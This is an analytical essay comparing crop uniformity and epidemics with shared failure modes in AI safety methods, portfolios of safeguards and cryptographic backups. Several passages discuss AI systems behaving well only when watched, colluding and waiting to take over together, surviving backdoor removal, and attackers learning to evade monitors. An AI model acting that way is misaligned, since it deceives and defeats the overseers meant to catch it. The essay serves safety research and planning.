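A fungus overcomes a crop's resistance through random mutation, not by searching for weaknesses. A mutation spreads if it happens to let the fungus infect more plants, and this can happen quickly. The National Research Council warned that a single resistance gene usually gives only brief protection against pathogens that travel easily. It thought brief protection especially likely where plant and pathogen had evolved together, because some of the pathogens probably already have the genes to overcome the resistance.

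Human attackers can study a system, guess where it is weak and combine several partial successes. They also have a reason to focus on the most widely used system, since one successful attack on it gives them more targets, whereas spores land wherever the wind takes them. Popularity is therefore more dangerous for an AI system than the crop comparison suggests, at least when the attack is deliberate. Attackers can also be slower than a fungus, because they may lose interest or fear arrest.

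AI systems can also fail without an attacker. A model may meet a situation unlike anything in its training, and every copy may then make the same mistake. Drought and frost are better comparisons for this than disease. The National Research Council's definition of vulnerability includes such hazards, but weather, unlike disease, does not adapt when farmers overcome a crop's weakness to it.

The Council also gives the example of gray leaf spot, a minor disease of corn that became potentially important in the United States without any genetic change in the fungus. Breeders' trial plots may contain so little of a minor fungus that nobody notices when a new variety is more susceptible to it. When farming practices change and the fungus builds up, the weakness appears across the country. An AI developer's tests can likewise contain too few examples of a situation that later becomes common.

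Crops offer no real parallel to a misaligned AI system that causes harm in pursuit of its own goals. In a crop epidemic, the harm comes from a pathogen that attacks the plants, not from the plants themselves.

### Whether anyone would notice

Problems in an AI system may be harder to detect than crop diseases because the system might behave differently when it is being inspected. Blight leaves lesions that a farmer can see from the road. Banana plants infected with Panama disease can look healthy for months, but they don't change when an inspector arrives.

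Christiano explains how training could produce such behaviour. Suppose a system does something destructive, such as disabling the server it runs on, and its developers train it not to do that. It may learn to behave well or to misbehave only when nobody will find out. Either would avoid the penalty, and he thinks it is unclear which one training would teach. If developers train away each failure they catch, the failures that remain could be the ones they cannot catch or cannot correct. Crops differ in this respect, because pulling up diseased plants does not teach the others to hide their symptoms.

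Hubinger and his critic disagreed about whether deceptive AI systems would give warning before a disaster. Hubinger expected no warning by default, because similar systems could all wait until a joint attempt was likely to succeed. Another participant compared the systems to a ship's crew planning a mutiny. The sailors keep quiet until they are strong enough to win, so the captain may see no failed attempt before the mutiny, even though their discontent has grown gradually.

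The critic listed five ways a warning could arise. A system might be too incompetent to hide what it was doing, try a deceptive plan and get caught, or take a desperate risk because its developers were about to replace it. A person or another AI system might also demonstrate that it was misaligned. The critic thought that similarity between systems made only a demonstration by another AI system less likely. Hubinger thought similarity also made two of the others less likely, because systems acting together would be harder to catch and a system whose successor had the same goals would have less reason to take a desperate risk.

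The critic also gave estimates, on the assumption that AI capabilities grow without a sudden jump and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AI systems could do each kind of harm:

| Warning | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Deception that does minor damage | 95% |
| Deception comparable to a crime, such as embezzlement by an AI system in charge of a company | 90% |
| Major damage | 60% |
| A failed attempt to take over the world | 20% |

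These are one person's guesses, but they show that much of the dispute was about what counts as a warning. The critic would count deception that researchers found in a laboratory, while Hubinger counted only real harm by a system in use. Christiano is closer to the critic on this point, since he thinks that if the problem is real, researchers have a very good chance of demonstrating it in the laboratory first. He is less sure that people would stop in response.

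### Recovering from a failure

Corn farmers who lost their crop in 1970 could plant again in 1971. A farmer with a 1% annual chance of losing a whole harvest loses, on average, 0.3 of a harvest over thirty years. A 1% annual chance of an irreversible catastrophe means a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of one over the same period, and later good years can't make up for it. Farmers can also learn how often a crop fails from repeated losses, but nobody can learn the frequency of an irreversible catastrophe that way.

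The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Chestnut blight destroyed trees that no farmer could replace the following spring. Most AI failures are ordinary errors or breakdowns from which people recover, and the reasoning about crop losses applies well to these. If a fault puts one company's AI model out of action for a day, customers who can switch to another company's model lose less.

Software is much quicker to replace than seed. *Global hybrid rice*, by Tran and Nguyen, reports that in China in 1995, one hectare used to multiply a male-sterile line gave enough seed for 50 hectares of seed production, which supplied 6,000 hectares of farmland. At those rates, new seed for the country's 17 million hectares of hybrid rice would have required about 2,800 hectares of the sterile line and then, in a later planting, about 142,000 hectares of seed fields. An AI developer can copy a corrected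 model to every data centre it uses within hours, or go back to the previous version while it works on a correction.

That speed is useful only if a sound version exists. Corn breeders had normal cytoplasm to return to. If the flaw lies in a training method that every AI developer uses, the previous version and competitors' models may have it too. Developers would then have to invent a new method, which could take longer than two seasons of seed production. They also cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights (its internal numbers).

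### Uniform crops that have not had such an epidemic

Writers who warn against uniformity choose corn and the Gros Michel because those crops failed. Judging how dangerous uniformity is also requires counting crops that were just as uniform and did not fail. Sorghum and Chinese hybrid rice are the fairest comparisons with corn, because their breeders also relied on male-sterile cytoplasm.

Sorghum breeders have relied on a cytoplasm called milo, or A1, for about seventy years. They identified it in 1952 among the offspring of two varieties, milo and kafir, according to *Development of InDels markers for the identification of cytoplasmic male sterility*. *Newly Developed Restorer Lines of Sorghum* reports that hybrids bred with it yielded 20 to 40% more than ordinary varieties on average and soon became widespread. *Identification of stable restorers and high-yielding hybrids*, published in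 2024, still describes milo as the source of most commercial sorghum hybrids worldwide, although breeders know of at least three alternatives. It warns that this uniformity could lead to an epidemic, but the example it gives is the corn blight rather than an epidemic in sorghum.

Some attempts to diversify sorghum add variety to the nuclear genes but not to the cytoplasm, the component that failed in corn. *Discovering useful genetic variation in the seed parent gene pool* describes a breeding population that researchers created to widen the narrow range of American seed parents. They deliberately chose founders that work with milo cytoplasm.

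The history of hybrid rice is shorter and better documented. According to *Unraveling Advances in Rice Male Sterility Systems*, the Chinese breeder Yuan Longping's team found a wild rice plant with defective pollen on the island of Hainan in 1970, and the plant had led to the first usable sterile line by 1972. Farmers began growing the hybrids commercially in 1976. The plant's cytoplasm, known as wild-abortive, has since gone into more than 300 hybrids.

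Chinese breeders knew about the corn blight and tried from the start to find other cytoplasms. Yet in 1989 Pan, Den and colleagues still warned in *New cytoplasmic source of male sterility in rice* that hybrids on more than 6.6 million hectares basically had the wild-abortive type. *Development of Cytoplasmic Male Sterile IR24 and IR64 Using CW-CMS/Rf17 System* cites an estimate that this type accounted for about 90% of the rice hybrids produced in China and all those developed elsewhere.

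The share of wild-abortive cytoplasm later fell, according to *Workable male sterility systems for hybrid rice* (Huang, E and colleagues, 2014), which puts it below 55% of the Chinese hybrids that depend on sterile cytoplasm. By 2012, a third of all hybrid rice land was planted with another kind of hybrid, bred from plants whose nuclear genes make them sterile in long days or high temperatures. Together, these figures imply that wild-abortive cytoplasm was in less than 37% of the hybrid crop.

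Much of this diversity is only in the names. Huang and colleagues report that at least six of the other cytoplasm types share the wild-abortive type's sterility gene, *WA352*. In 2002 the wild-abortive type covered 48% of the land planted with cytoplasm-based hybrids, and adding the types now known to share its gene raises the figure to nearly 99%. If *WA352* had been as dangerous as the corresponding gene in corn, the apparent variety of cytoplasms would have protected very little of the crop. The newer hybrids have a similar problem. More than 95% of the sterile lines used to breed them descend from three original plants, and Huang and colleagues traced two of those three to the same mutation.

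Even so, neither crop seems to have had an epidemic like the corn blight because of its cytoplasm, possibly because their cytoplasms lack the weakness. Rice's *WA352* protein appears in the anthers, which make the pollen, but Huang and colleagues report that researchers did not find it in the leaves. The corn protein was present in leaves, where the blight's toxin could reach it. A toxin that acted on the rice protein might therefore spoil pollen that is already useless in the sterile line, without killing the leaves of the farmer's crop. Nobody has found such a toxin, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

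Another possibility is that a pathogen able to attack the crop has not yet arrived. The National Research Council noted that coffee in Latin America long escaped a rust from Asia and Africa. In 1993, rubber plantations in Africa and Southeast Asia were still free of a leaf blight from the Amazon, where rubber trees originated. Those crops did well because the disease was absent, not because they could resist it. *An unedited 1.1 kb mitochondrial orfB gene transcript*, a 2010 study of wild-abortive rice, reports no sign that the cytoplasm is vulnerable to disease but still recommends finding other cytoplasms.

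The shared cytoplasm in rice held up, but other shared traits failed, so rice does not show that uniformity is harmless in general. For example, a gene from a wild rice protected many Asian varieties against grassy stunt virus for about a decade, until a new form of the virus overcame it.

A rough calculation shows how much sorghum and rice should reduce the concern raised by corn. Sorghum hybrids have been widely used for about 65 years, and hybrid rice had been widely used for 36 years by 2012, for a total of about 100 crop-years without a known epidemic due to the cytoplasm. If the annual risk for each crop had been 5%, the chance of no epidemic in that time would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. If it had been 1%, the chance would be 37%. The record is therefore strong evidence against an annual risk as high as 5% in these crops, but it is consistent with a risk of 1%.

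For farmers, a 1% annual risk of losing 15% of the crop means an average loss of 0.15% a year. Hybrid rice yields at least 15 to 20% more than the best ordinary varieties, so relying on one cytoplasm was much better than having no hybrids, though a tested second cytoplasm would have reduced the risk at little cost. A shared component can fail disastrously, as it did in corn, or last for decades, as in sorghum and rice. The sorghum and rice cases make the third of the five claims, that something will sooner or later expose the weakness, less certain for any particular component. They are much less reassuring about a failure that could be irreversible, for which even a 1% annual risk would be far too high.

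## Designing a portfolio of AI safety methods

Even a small chance of an irreversible failure is too high, so a developer needs several safety methods that are unlikely to fail under the same conditions. A safety portfolio is the set of methods that a developer, funder or government supports, whether in use or in reserve. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods under seven conditions to see which methods share failure modes, and they knew of no earlier study devoted to that question.

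### Seven methods under seven conditions

Three of the methods fit easily into how developers already train models. In human feedback training, a post-training method, people compare a model's answers. AI feedback training replaces or supplements those people with a model that judges answers against written rules. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.

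The other four depart further from current practice. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, trains those systems on the combined result and repeats the process. Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's internal activity that are associated with concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. Scientist AI, proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals.

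Dung and Mai asked whether each method has a real chance of failing under these conditions:

- Safety tax: developers cannot or will not pay what the method costs in money or performance.
- Capability jumps: AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden leaps.
- Early deception: models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' goals.
- Collusion: AI systems work together to defeat the method.
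- Emergent misalignment: narrow training, for example on writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many unrelated areas.
- Hard-to-check work: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Dangerous generalisation: what a model learns from safety training does not carry over safely, so that it may behave well only in situations like those in training.

Their table gives these verdicts:

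| Method | Fails under | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Capability jumps, early deception, emergent misalignment, hard-to-check work, dangerous generalisation | |
| AI feedback | The same five, and collusion | |
| Weak-to-strong training | The same six as AI feedback | |
| Debate | Capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard-to-check work, dangerous generalisation | Safety tax |
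| Representation engineering | Early deception, dangerous generalisation | |
| Iterated amplification | Safety tax, dangerous generalisation | |
| Scientist AI | Safety tax | Capability jumps, collusion |

The three cheap methods have nearly identical rows because all of them adjust a pretrained model according to a judge's assessment of its answers. All three may fail if a model can make statements that its judge cannot assess, or can fake good behaviour. Human feedback avoids collusion only because its judges are people and no small group of them has much influence. A developer that used all three methods would still be exposed to five of the seven conditions, the same number as with human feedback alone.

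Dung and Mai reached these verdicts by reasoning from the literature. They ran no experiments of their own and called the analysis highly exploratory. A mark in the table means that a failure is possible but does not indicate how likely it is. The table also leaves out weaknesses specific to one method, so a method with few marks against it could still be unreliable. For example, representation engineering might fail if dangerous behaviour has no stable pattern inside the model, and debate might fail if falsehoods are easier to argue for than truths.

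The table is the same in Dung and Mai's October 2025 preprint and the version published in 2026, and it conflicts with the text of both in three places. In the table, early deception and collusion are not failure modes for iterated amplification, but according to the text, AI systems working on different parts of a task may deceive or collude. The table marks capability jumps as unclear for Scientist AI, but the text describes them as a failure mode. In the discussion, dangerous generalisation is not a failure mode for representation engineering, but both the table and the detailed analysis list it as one.

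The detailed analysis is the better guide because it gives reasons. In that analysis, iterated amplification fails under four conditions instead of two, and Scientist AI under two instead of one. This strengthens Dung and Mai's preference for Scientist AI over iterated amplification. They also favoured Scientist AI because it does not need people to split up every task and its abilities have no obvious limit.

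### The case for combining debate with representation engineering

Dung and Mai think combining debate with representation engineering is very promising, because each covers most of the other's weaknesses. Debaters have an incentive to expose each other's deception, and honest strategies provably succeed under idealised assumptions. Representation engineering does not depend on a judge, so it should still work when debaters collude or when work is hard to check. It may also be able to suppress the internal patterns associated with emergent misalignment. Only dangerous generalisation defeats both methods, and neither seems to cost as much as Scientist AI.

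However, most of this protection comes from representation engineering. If a developer combined it with ordinary human feedback, the two methods would share two failure conditions, early deception and dangerous generalisation. Replacing human feedback with debate removes only early deception as a shared condition. The extra value of debate in this pair therefore depends on the single judgement that early deception would not make debate fail. Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general model trained with debate, and they call it an open question whether debate works in practice.

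The table also covers only one condition at a time. If models learn early to deceive and also collude, deception could defeat representation engineering while collusion defeats debate. These conditions could easily occur together, since a model that hides its goals from its developers has a reason to cooperate with another model that does the same. The combination of methods is worth testing because it requires fairly few resources, but Dung and Mai's claim that it would prevent "almost all" failure modes is too strong.

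Scientist AI costs more because its developers would have to train it from scratch in an unfamiliar way. For the foreseeable future it would probably also be much less capable than an ordinary model, so a company that relied on it could fall behind its competitors. Its designers also propose using it to check what an ordinary model does, which might be cheaper. The company would then lose less capability, but would have to find out whether Scientist AI could collude with the model it was checking.

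### When a weaker method adds more

Suppose a developer's monitor misses 10% of dangerous acts by an AI system, and the developer can afford one improvement. The developer could refine the monitor until it misses 6%. Alternatively, the developer could add a similar monitor that misses only 8% of all dangerous acts, but misses 70% of those that get past the first. The third option is to add an unrelated check that misses 30% of all dangerous acts, including 30% of those that get past the first monitor.

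| Safeguards in use | Dangerous acts that nothing catches |
|---|---|
| Existing monitor | 10% |
| Existing monitor and a similar one | 0.10 × 0.70 = 7% |
| Refined monitor | 6% |
| Existing monitor and an unrelated check | 0.10 × 0.30 = 3% |

The unrelated check is by far the weakest of the three on its own, but it is the best one to add. It would remain the best choice as long as it missed less than 60% of the acts that get past the first monitor. A developer could estimate this miss rate by collecting the test cases that its monitor has missed and running each candidate on those alone, since a candidate's score on the whole test would be misleading.

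The answer changes if the developer has no monitor yet, in which case it should choose the one that misses 8%. It also changes if the unrelated method has to replace the existing monitor rather than run alongside it, because 30% of dangerous acts would then get through instead of 10%. This is why it matters whether Scientist AI can work as a check on ordinary models.

The choice is harder when the unrelated check is unproven. If it has a probability *p* of working as described and otherwise catches nothing, the expected share of missed acts is 10% − 7% × *p*. This is lower than the refined monitor's 6% only if *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%. A developer could justify backing a less likely idea if a small trial would show whether the check worked before the developer spent the rest of the money. Developers therefore have reason to fund many cheap trials of unusual methods and to be much more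 selective about which ones they build at full scale.

### An inventory of shared components

A safety portfolio could begin with a list of what AI systems share, just as the 1972 study of American crops began with a tally of what farmers grew. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to make a similar list of where they depend on cryptography and to prepare to upgrade those places, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Urge Post-Quantum Shift as AI Advances Affect Cryptography* (2026).

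Outsiders still have to guess at much of this information for leading AI models. A useful inventory would record each model's base model, the teacher models whose outputs it learned from, who or what judged its answers in training, and which models monitor it in use. It should also list the safety tests used on each model, since two developers using the same tests could miss the same flaw.

Most of this would take a developer little effort to write down. Disclosing it publicly is riskier, because competitors would learn how the model was made and attackers would learn which component to study. A regulator or outside assessor could keep the details confidential and publish only totals, such as how many leading models learned from the same teacher model.

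An inventory can help developers decide what to test, but it can't reveal a weakness that nobody has tested for. If corn breeders had known exactly how widely Texas cytoplasm was used in 1965, they still wouldn't have known that it was dangerous, but they could have seen that testing it thoroughly was more valuable than testing any single inbred line. An AI inventory could guide testing in the same way. It would be least reliable where developers don't know what their models have inherited, for example from web text written by another company's model.

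### Reserve methods and stored models

Dung and Mai suggest keeping some alignment methods in reserve. Their example is a way of training AI agents not to resist shutdown, which developers could adopt if resistance became a serious problem under current methods. Duvick likewise counted reserves among the four defences of American crops, but the seed furthest from commercial use took breeders longest to turn into a crop.

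A company has little reason to pay for a method that makes its product worse and that it may never need. Dung and Mai therefore think publicly funded programmes are better placed to develop Scientist AI. Donors also fund LawZero, a nonprofit organisation that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 to work on Scientist AI. Governments and donors can support research when companies lose interest, as the British government did with banana breeding after United Fruit closed its programme.

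The British programme also shows the limits of this approach, because its resistant bananas did not suit the trade. A charity can pay for theory and small experiments, but a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Testing this requires staff and enough computing power to train a large model, and researchers must also record how much the method reduces the model's capability. Public funders would get more from testing one unusual method at that scale, and retesting it as models improve, than from many untested proposals.

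Developers can also keep old models. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Storing weights is cheap compared with training a model, and old models could be very useful for research. For example, if a dangerous trait appeared in a new model, researchers could check which earlier models also had it, much as Worf compared corn plants with and without Texas cytoplasm.

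A stored AI model is a poorer replacement than stored seed of a good crop variety, because it may have the same flaw as the model it replaces and may also be too weak for the work that people now expect of AI. In an extreme case described by Dung and Mai, AI systems as limited as those of 2010 could not cause a catastrophe, but a proposal to build nothing better would fail because too many people would refuse to give up the benefits. A more recent model would be closer to current abilities and so more useful as a substitute, but it is also more likely to share the flaw. A model trained by a different method to about the current level would avoid both problems, but developers would have to train it separately rather than rely on stored weights.

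### A backup in cryptography

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been building a reserve of this kind for encryption. Computers must agree on a secret key before they can communicate privately over a public network. Much of the older cryptography for agreeing on a key depends on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. NIST began looking for replacements in 2016 and published its main one, ML-KEM, in August 2024. ML-KEM depends on hard problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

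In March 2025 NIST (2025) chose HQC, which relies on different mathematics (error-correcting codes), as a backup to ML-KEM. HQC needs more computing and sends more data, so NIST still recommends ML-KEM for general use. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2025) explain in *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* that NIST wanted a backup to reduce the risk that one mathematical breakthrough would leave no usable standard.

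NIST had considered four candidates, all with different foundations from ML-KEM, and their histories show why an untested idea is a weak reserve:

| Candidate | What happened |
|---|---|
| SIKE | Researchers broke it early in the evaluation, and its designers advised people to stop using it |
| BIKE | Its designers had underestimated how often decryption fails, which left it open to attack, and it would probably have needed changes |
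| Classic McEliece | NIST passed it over for now, citing limited interest and a possible clash with an international standard; its public keys take up at least 261,120 bytes, against 2,249 for the smallest version of HQC |
| HQC | NIST selected it |

Classic McEliece had appealed to some users as the cautious choice. In October 2026, *Classic McEliece* (Ivezic, 2026) reported that researchers now think recovering a key would take less work than its designers had claimed. No practical attack exists, but Germany's cybersecurity agency advised against new uses. AI is also speeding up this kind of testing. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a much-improved attack on HAWK, a digital signature candidate that NIST was still evaluating. The work took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New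 Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Finding such a weakness in a candidate is far better than finding it in a standard that everybody uses.

Two announcements late in 2026 showed the value of NIST's preparations. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for attacking some structured-lattice problems of the type behind ML-KEM. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of outside cryptographers, found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of ML-KEM. But the group expected the attack to improve, and it exploits the kind of regular structure that makes these lattices efficient. If the attack became practical, the same structure would make ML-KEM both efficient and vulnerable, just as one gene made Texas cytoplasm both convenient and vulnerable.

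Most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM, as do the messaging services Signal and iMessage, according to Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026). HQC is not ready to replace it. NIST had expected to publish a draft standard for HQC within about a year of choosing it, but NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the project's record of announcements, listed no draft by late October 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) reports that NIST had no current plans for another backup method of agreeing on keys. HQC also resembles ML-KEM in overall design and uses a regular structure of its own to keep its keys small, though nobody has shown that the lattice attack works against it.

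In the second announcement, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws had always been there. They do not affect NIST's new standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies decided to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

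This is good evidence for preparing replacements, but the finished standards were the replacement that proved useful, not HQC. NIST had developed those standards to resist quantum computers, and they avoided a different danger because they did not depend on the same mathematics. NIST took seven years and eight months from its call for candidates to its first finished standards. At that pace, a process started in December 2026 would have produced its first standards in August 2034.

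Even a finished replacement takes time to install. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the NSA warned some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. But Ryan advised users of ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a rushed change was a greater risk than the new lattice attack.

AI developers would find it harder to build such a reserve. Cryptographers can define exactly what it means to break a system, publish the design and let everyone try. AI developers have no comparable definition of a well-aligned model, and a method that passes every test on today's models may fail on more capable ones. An AI safety method would therefore deserve less confidence than HQC even after as many years of testing, and would need new tests with each generation of models.

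### Different safeguards in one system

Developers already layer their safeguards, at least in principle. Dung and Mai note that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans against misuse. For encryption, CIRG similarly encourages hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker has to defeat both.

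Adding layers is not enough if they share a weakness. Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on a model with a backdoor, meaning it behaved badly only when a particular trigger appeared in its instructions. Human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour and training against attacks did not reliably remove the backdoor, even when combined. All three corrected behaviour that showed up in training, and the backdoor stayed hidden unless the trigger appeared. A method based on examining the model's internals might have worked better, because it would not have depended on someone finding the trigger.

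Safeguards that differ from each other also raise more false alarms in total than similar ones. Suppose each of three safeguards wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests. If they all block the same requests, together they block 1%. If their mistakes are independent, they block 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. A developer that removes whichever safeguard causes the most complaints could easily remove the one that differs most from the others. It should first check how many dangerous requests only that safeguard catches.

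Training can also make safeguards less independent. Dung and Mai worry that a model trained with representation engineering may learn to deceive more effectively instead of becoming honest. The developer would then lose a way to detect deception as well as a way to prevent it. A prudent developer would keep at least one detector out of training.

Pathogens can overcome a pyramid of resistance genes one gene at a time, so attackers should not be able to practise on each layer of safety methods separately. If a company sells its monitor as a separate product, an attacker can learn to evade the monitor first and then attack the model it protects. Keeping the monitor private would help, but it would also keep outside researchers from finding its flaws.

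### Early warning

Outside tests and incident reports could give AI developers early warning of problems, much as breeders warn each other about new diseases. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for problems that their own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than Anthropic's own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable to simulated abuse, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. These results showed that one company's models can differ considerably in safety. But two developers who think about safety in similar ways may omit the same tests, so assessors who use other methods would add more.

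Incident reports have the advantage of describing real events. In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a report the following month, OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Such reports are embarrassing to publish and may help attackers, so companies have reasons to delay them or leave out details. To be useful to other developers, a report has to identify the method or component that failed so they can check whether they use it too. An inventory of what each developer uses would show whom to warn first.

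The way the cryptographic discoveries were disclosed shows how to warn people without publishing an attack. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government first and withheld their methods, but told the public which standards were safe to move to. Anthropic also gave its lattice results to several outside cryptographers two weeks before their assessment appeared. An AI developer that found a flaw in a common training method could do much the same, but it might have no safe alternative to recommend.

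People also ignore warnings. The chief distributor of inbred corn ignored Worf's, and most pinto bean growers ignored Adams's. A warning system for AI would need someone with the authority to act on a report, and agreement beforehand about what evidence would require a developer to stop using a method. Otherwise each company would have to decide whether to give up a profitable model just when doing so would cost it the most.

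CIRG asked AI companies to report failed attacks on encryption as well as successful ones, including what they tried and how much effort they made. The same practice would improve safety testing. The result of the 1963 corn trial would have been falsely reassuring if Hooker had published it alone. A full report would have recorded which fungus the plants had faced, so readers could have asked for a test with another fungus.
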